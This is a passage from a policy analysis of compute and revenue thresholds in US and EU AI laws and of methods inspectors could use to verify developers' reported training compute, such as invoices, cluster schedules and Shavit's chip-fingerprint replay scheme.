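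### Dollars, FLOP and revenue in American laws

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers calculate the cost of their training compute at average cloud prices when training began. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if that cost exceeded $100 million. A fixed method was better than company accounts because amortised cost is about half of rental cost on average. A company free to use its own books could have reported a $140 million run as $70 million.

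The developer would still have had to estimate the average cloud price. On H100s at 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP take about 70 million GPU-hours. That costs $140 million at $2 an hour but $98 million at $1.40, so a developer near the threshold would have had a reason to quote the discounted prices in long-term contracts. Falling prices would also have exempted larger and larger models. At the 2025 rental price of $1.30 an hour per H100-equivalent, and at 30% of peak 8-bit speed, 10²⁶ FLOP cost $61 million. Newsom objected to the focus on large and expensive models, arguing that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

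California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, drops the earlier bill's cost test. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million computing-cost test, but the state replaced it with a similar revenue test.

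| Law | Compute test | Money test | Where a developer could aim low |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Distillation from a larger model, choice of method |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ | More than $100 million at cloud prices | The assumed hourly price |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | What counts as training |
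| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | What counts as training |

Revenue is much harder to understate than training cost, because auditors and tax authorities check it too. But it measures the size of the company and is a poor guide to the size of its models. MiniMax took in $53 million in nine months of 2025, so it could train a very large model and still avoid the heavier duties under California's SB 53. The law also doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate its data would exceed 10²⁶ under the EU's counting method, but could argue that it stayed below that figure under California's.

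The largest developers have little incentive to report low. At 30% of peak speed, Astra's training run would have used about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP every 30 days, so OpenAI couldn't plausibly claim to fall below any of these thresholds. The incentive is strongest for companies just behind the leaders.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An audit makes underreporting riskier, even where the definition is loose, because someone outside the company may ask for the calculation. This depends on the audit's scope, since an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its safety plan has no reason to examine its chip logs.

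### What inspectors can check

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses how hard it is to verify reported compute and calls for standard methods. An inspector could ask any developer for the kinds of records that would settle the questions about V3: invoices for the price, training records for the token count, and the cluster's schedule to separate the final run from everything else. Logs from the chips would also show their utilisation.

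The records are most useful in combination. Suppose invoices show that a company had 10,000 H100s for a full year, or 87.6 million GPU-hours, and its schedule lists 60 million hours of named jobs and 15 million hours of idle time. The remaining 12.6 million hours would be enough for about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. A 14% gap in the records of a fairly small fleet could therefore hide the training of a model well over the EU's threshold. An inspector could find the gap by adding up the scheduled hours and comparing them with the invoiced total, but an outsider with satellite images could not.

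Records held by someone else are better evidence than a company's own logs, which the company can alter. OpenAI rents nearly all its computing, so its cloud suppliers have their own count of the computing hours it uses. An inspector at Google, which owns its chips and data centres, would have to rely much more on internal records.

The same schedule could show how much computing went into safety tests, provided the company labels those jobs consistently. Data on staff time would have to come from payroll records. Martino Lena argues that access alone won't be enough, even if the EU accepts a Hungarian proposal to place its own safety teams inside the companies. Developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and she wants them to disclose those choices. These choices also largely determine the cost of testing, because they set the number of attempts and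 the token limit.

### Replaying a training run

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a three-part scheme for checking training records without taking the developer's word for them. The Chinchilla of the title is a DeepMind language model.

1. Software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model parameters in the chip's memory. The fingerprint is a short code that changes completely if the parameters change at all.
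2. The developer keeps a transcript of every large run, with the data in order, the settings and regular saved copies of the model.
3. Governments track who owns large numbers of chips, so that nobody can build up a secret cluster.

Inspectors pick chips at random, read the fingerprints saved on them and ask the developer for the transcript that explains each one. They then rerun parts of the transcript on hardware that both sides trust. If the rerun starts from one saved copy of the model and reproduces the next, and the fingerprints match, that part of the training happened as described. A fingerprint that fits no transcript points to an undeclared run. If such a run used 1% of a company's chips and each of those chips saved a fingerprint during the run, a random sample of 300 of the company's chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

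Rerunning a small part of the training is fairly cheap. If the developer saved 10,000 copies of the model during training, rerunning 30 of the stretches between them takes 0.3% of the original computing, or about $1.5 million for a run that cost as much as Grok 4's. If the developer had faked a tenth of the stretches, 30 random checks would have a 4% chance of missing all the faked ones.

Random checks are unlikely to catch a developer who underreports in the most obvious way, by cutting a long block out of the middle of the transcript. Only the stretch joining the two remaining parts would fail to reproduce, and 30 checks would hit it 0.3% of the time. Proof-of-learning, an earlier method by Jia and colleagues (2021), helps because it reruns the stretches in which the parameters changed most. The inspector must also check that the first saved copy of the model is untrained, because otherwise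 the developer could train it for weeks before the transcript begins.

Shavit's scheme requires a lot of cooperation from the developer, though it doesn't rely on the developer's honesty. The developer has to run the fingerprinting software, store the transcripts, let inspectors reach the chips and help them reproduce its training code. If it refuses, inspectors learn only that it refused, so the scheme needs a law or treaty to compel cooperation. A verified transcript also gives only the FLOP of one run. To work out the cost, the inspector would still need invoices for the price and the cluster's schedule for everything outside that run.

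Later work has addressed some of the technical problems. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to look for signs that a saved model has memorised the data its developer says it was just trained on. This makes it harder for a developer to pass off one dataset as another.

Another problem is that different chips round numbers differently, so an honest rerun can drift from the original. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer record its rounding decisions and reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B has about 3,500 times as many.

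Cryptography could in principle let a developer prove that it trained a model as stated without revealing the data or parameters. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving the 68,000 steps of Megatron-Turing NLG one after another would take almost two years, even if each step took no longer to prove for a model with 530 billion parameters.
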